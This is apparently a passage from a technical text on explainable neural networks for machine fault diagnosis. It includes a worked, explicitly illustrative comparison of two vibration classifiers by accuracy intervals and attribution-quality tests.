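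Some restrictions fit engineering data badly. A network without bias terms can't distinguish a recording from a louder copy, but overall loudness may be what identifies a failing machine. An additive model with one curve per frequency can't track a fault whose frequency changes with the machine's speed, unless order analysis first keeps the fault at a fixed position in the spectrum. A BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image patches, could detect a crack but would be poor at predicting whether a gripper can hold a part by two opposite faces.

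Using attributions to discard inputs is also risky. The 2024 review of fault diagnosis describes a monitoring method that uses LRP scores to remove redundant variables step by step. When two sensors normally agree, the one the network ignores looks redundant, but keeping it provides a backup and lets engineers detect when either fails.

The largest obstacle is usually the difference between the test data and real use. Mey and Neufeld trained and tested on separate measurements from the same rig, and they warn that another machine of the same type can vibrate quite differently. Felsberger cites a count in which only seven of the 64 papers that proposed reliability models in one journal in 2013 tried to validate them with field data. Simple architectures and exact attributions can't make up for this, but an attribution map that marks the resonances of a test rig can at least reveal the problem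 before deployment.

### A worked choice between two vibration classifiers

Suppose a factory wants to detect bearing faults in its pumps from vibration data, and a technician will use the attribution map to decide how to follow up each alarm. The figures in this example are illustrative.

An engineer collects recordings from 60 pumps, converts them to orders, and keeps 20 pumps for testing. No pump appears in both sets, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise individual pumps. The test set has 1,000 recordings, half of them with a fault. Before training, the engineer decides to accept a loss of up to 2.5 points of accuracy in return for better maps.

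The plain network has two convolutional blocks, like Mey and Neufeld's. Their network applies batch normalisation after the ReLU, but this one applies it directly after each convolution, which makes the two layers easier to merge for LRP. The stronger network is a deep residual network with attention. In half of the training recordings of each class, the engineer replaces one of 16 frequency bands, chosen at random, with its average in healthy pumps. This keeps the later deletion test from presenting either network with unfamiliar inputs.

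To compare the two networks fairly, the engineer explains both with Integrated Gradients, using the average healthy spectrum as the baseline. The engineer trains each network five times, and the table shows the run with the median accuracy.

| Test (illustrative figures) | Plain network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| Missed faults, out of 500 | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 500 | 14 | 10 |
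| Completeness error, 50 steps | 0.4% | 15% |
| Completeness error, 300 steps | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Rank correlation in the deletion test | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Positive attribution on the planted fault | 71% | 38% |
| Positive attribution on the decoy | 6% | 24% |

Both networks were tested on the same 1,000 recordings, so their difference in accuracy depends only on the recordings that exactly one of them got right. The stronger network alone was right on 20 and the plain one alone on 12. The difference is 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8 points, with a standard error of about √(20 + 12)/1,000, or 0.57 points. This gives a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.9 points. But recordings from the same pump resemble each other, so the engineer repeatedly resamples whole pumps instead, which widens the interval to between −0.6 and 2.2 points. The upper end is still below the limit of 2.5 points.

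The engineer also applies the error rates to the factory, where perhaps 1% of recordings contain a fault. Out of 1,000 recordings, the plain network would detect about 10 faults and raise 28 false alarms, while the stronger one would raise about 20 false alarms. Most alarms would be false with either network, so a map that helps the technician recognise false alarms is valuable.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the network's score from the baseline. If a recording raises the plain network's fault score from −1.5 at the baseline to 4.0, the attributions should sum to 5.5. If they sum to 5.48, the error is 0.4%. The stronger network needs more steps to get its error below 1%, which makes its maps slower to compute but doesn't disqualify it. This test catches numerical errors and bugs, but it can't show whether the attributions are on the right frequencies.

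**Deletion.** The engineer runs the single-deletion test by replacing each of the 16 bands in turn with its healthy average. The plain network's maps predict the drops in the fault score better, with a difference of 0.27 (interval 0.15 to 0.39, again from resampling pumps). However, the test can underrate maps of faults that show up in several bands at once.

The engineer trains a copy of each network on healthy recordings only, after adding the peaks of a known bearing defect to half of them. All the recordings also get a decoy, a tone whose strength varies at random regardless of class. The strength varies because the baseline would cancel a constant tone, which would make the test too easy. Both copies classify over 99% of new recordings correctly, so both have learned the planted fault. Most of the positive attribution in the plain copy's maps falls on the fault, while almost a quarter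 of it in the stronger copy's maps falls on the decoy. The copies have different weights from the networks the factory would use, so this tests each combination of architecture and attribution method, not the final network.

The engineer chooses the plain network because its possible loss of accuracy is within the limit and its maps did better in both tests of where the attribution falls.

A clear advantage in accuracy would reverse the choice. If the stronger network were 4 points more accurate, with an interval from 2.7 to 5.3, the whole interval would lie above the limit and the factory should use that network. The technician could then get explanations by deleting the 16 bands one at a time. If the interval ran from 0.5 to 3.5, it would include the limit, and the engineer should record more pumps before deciding.
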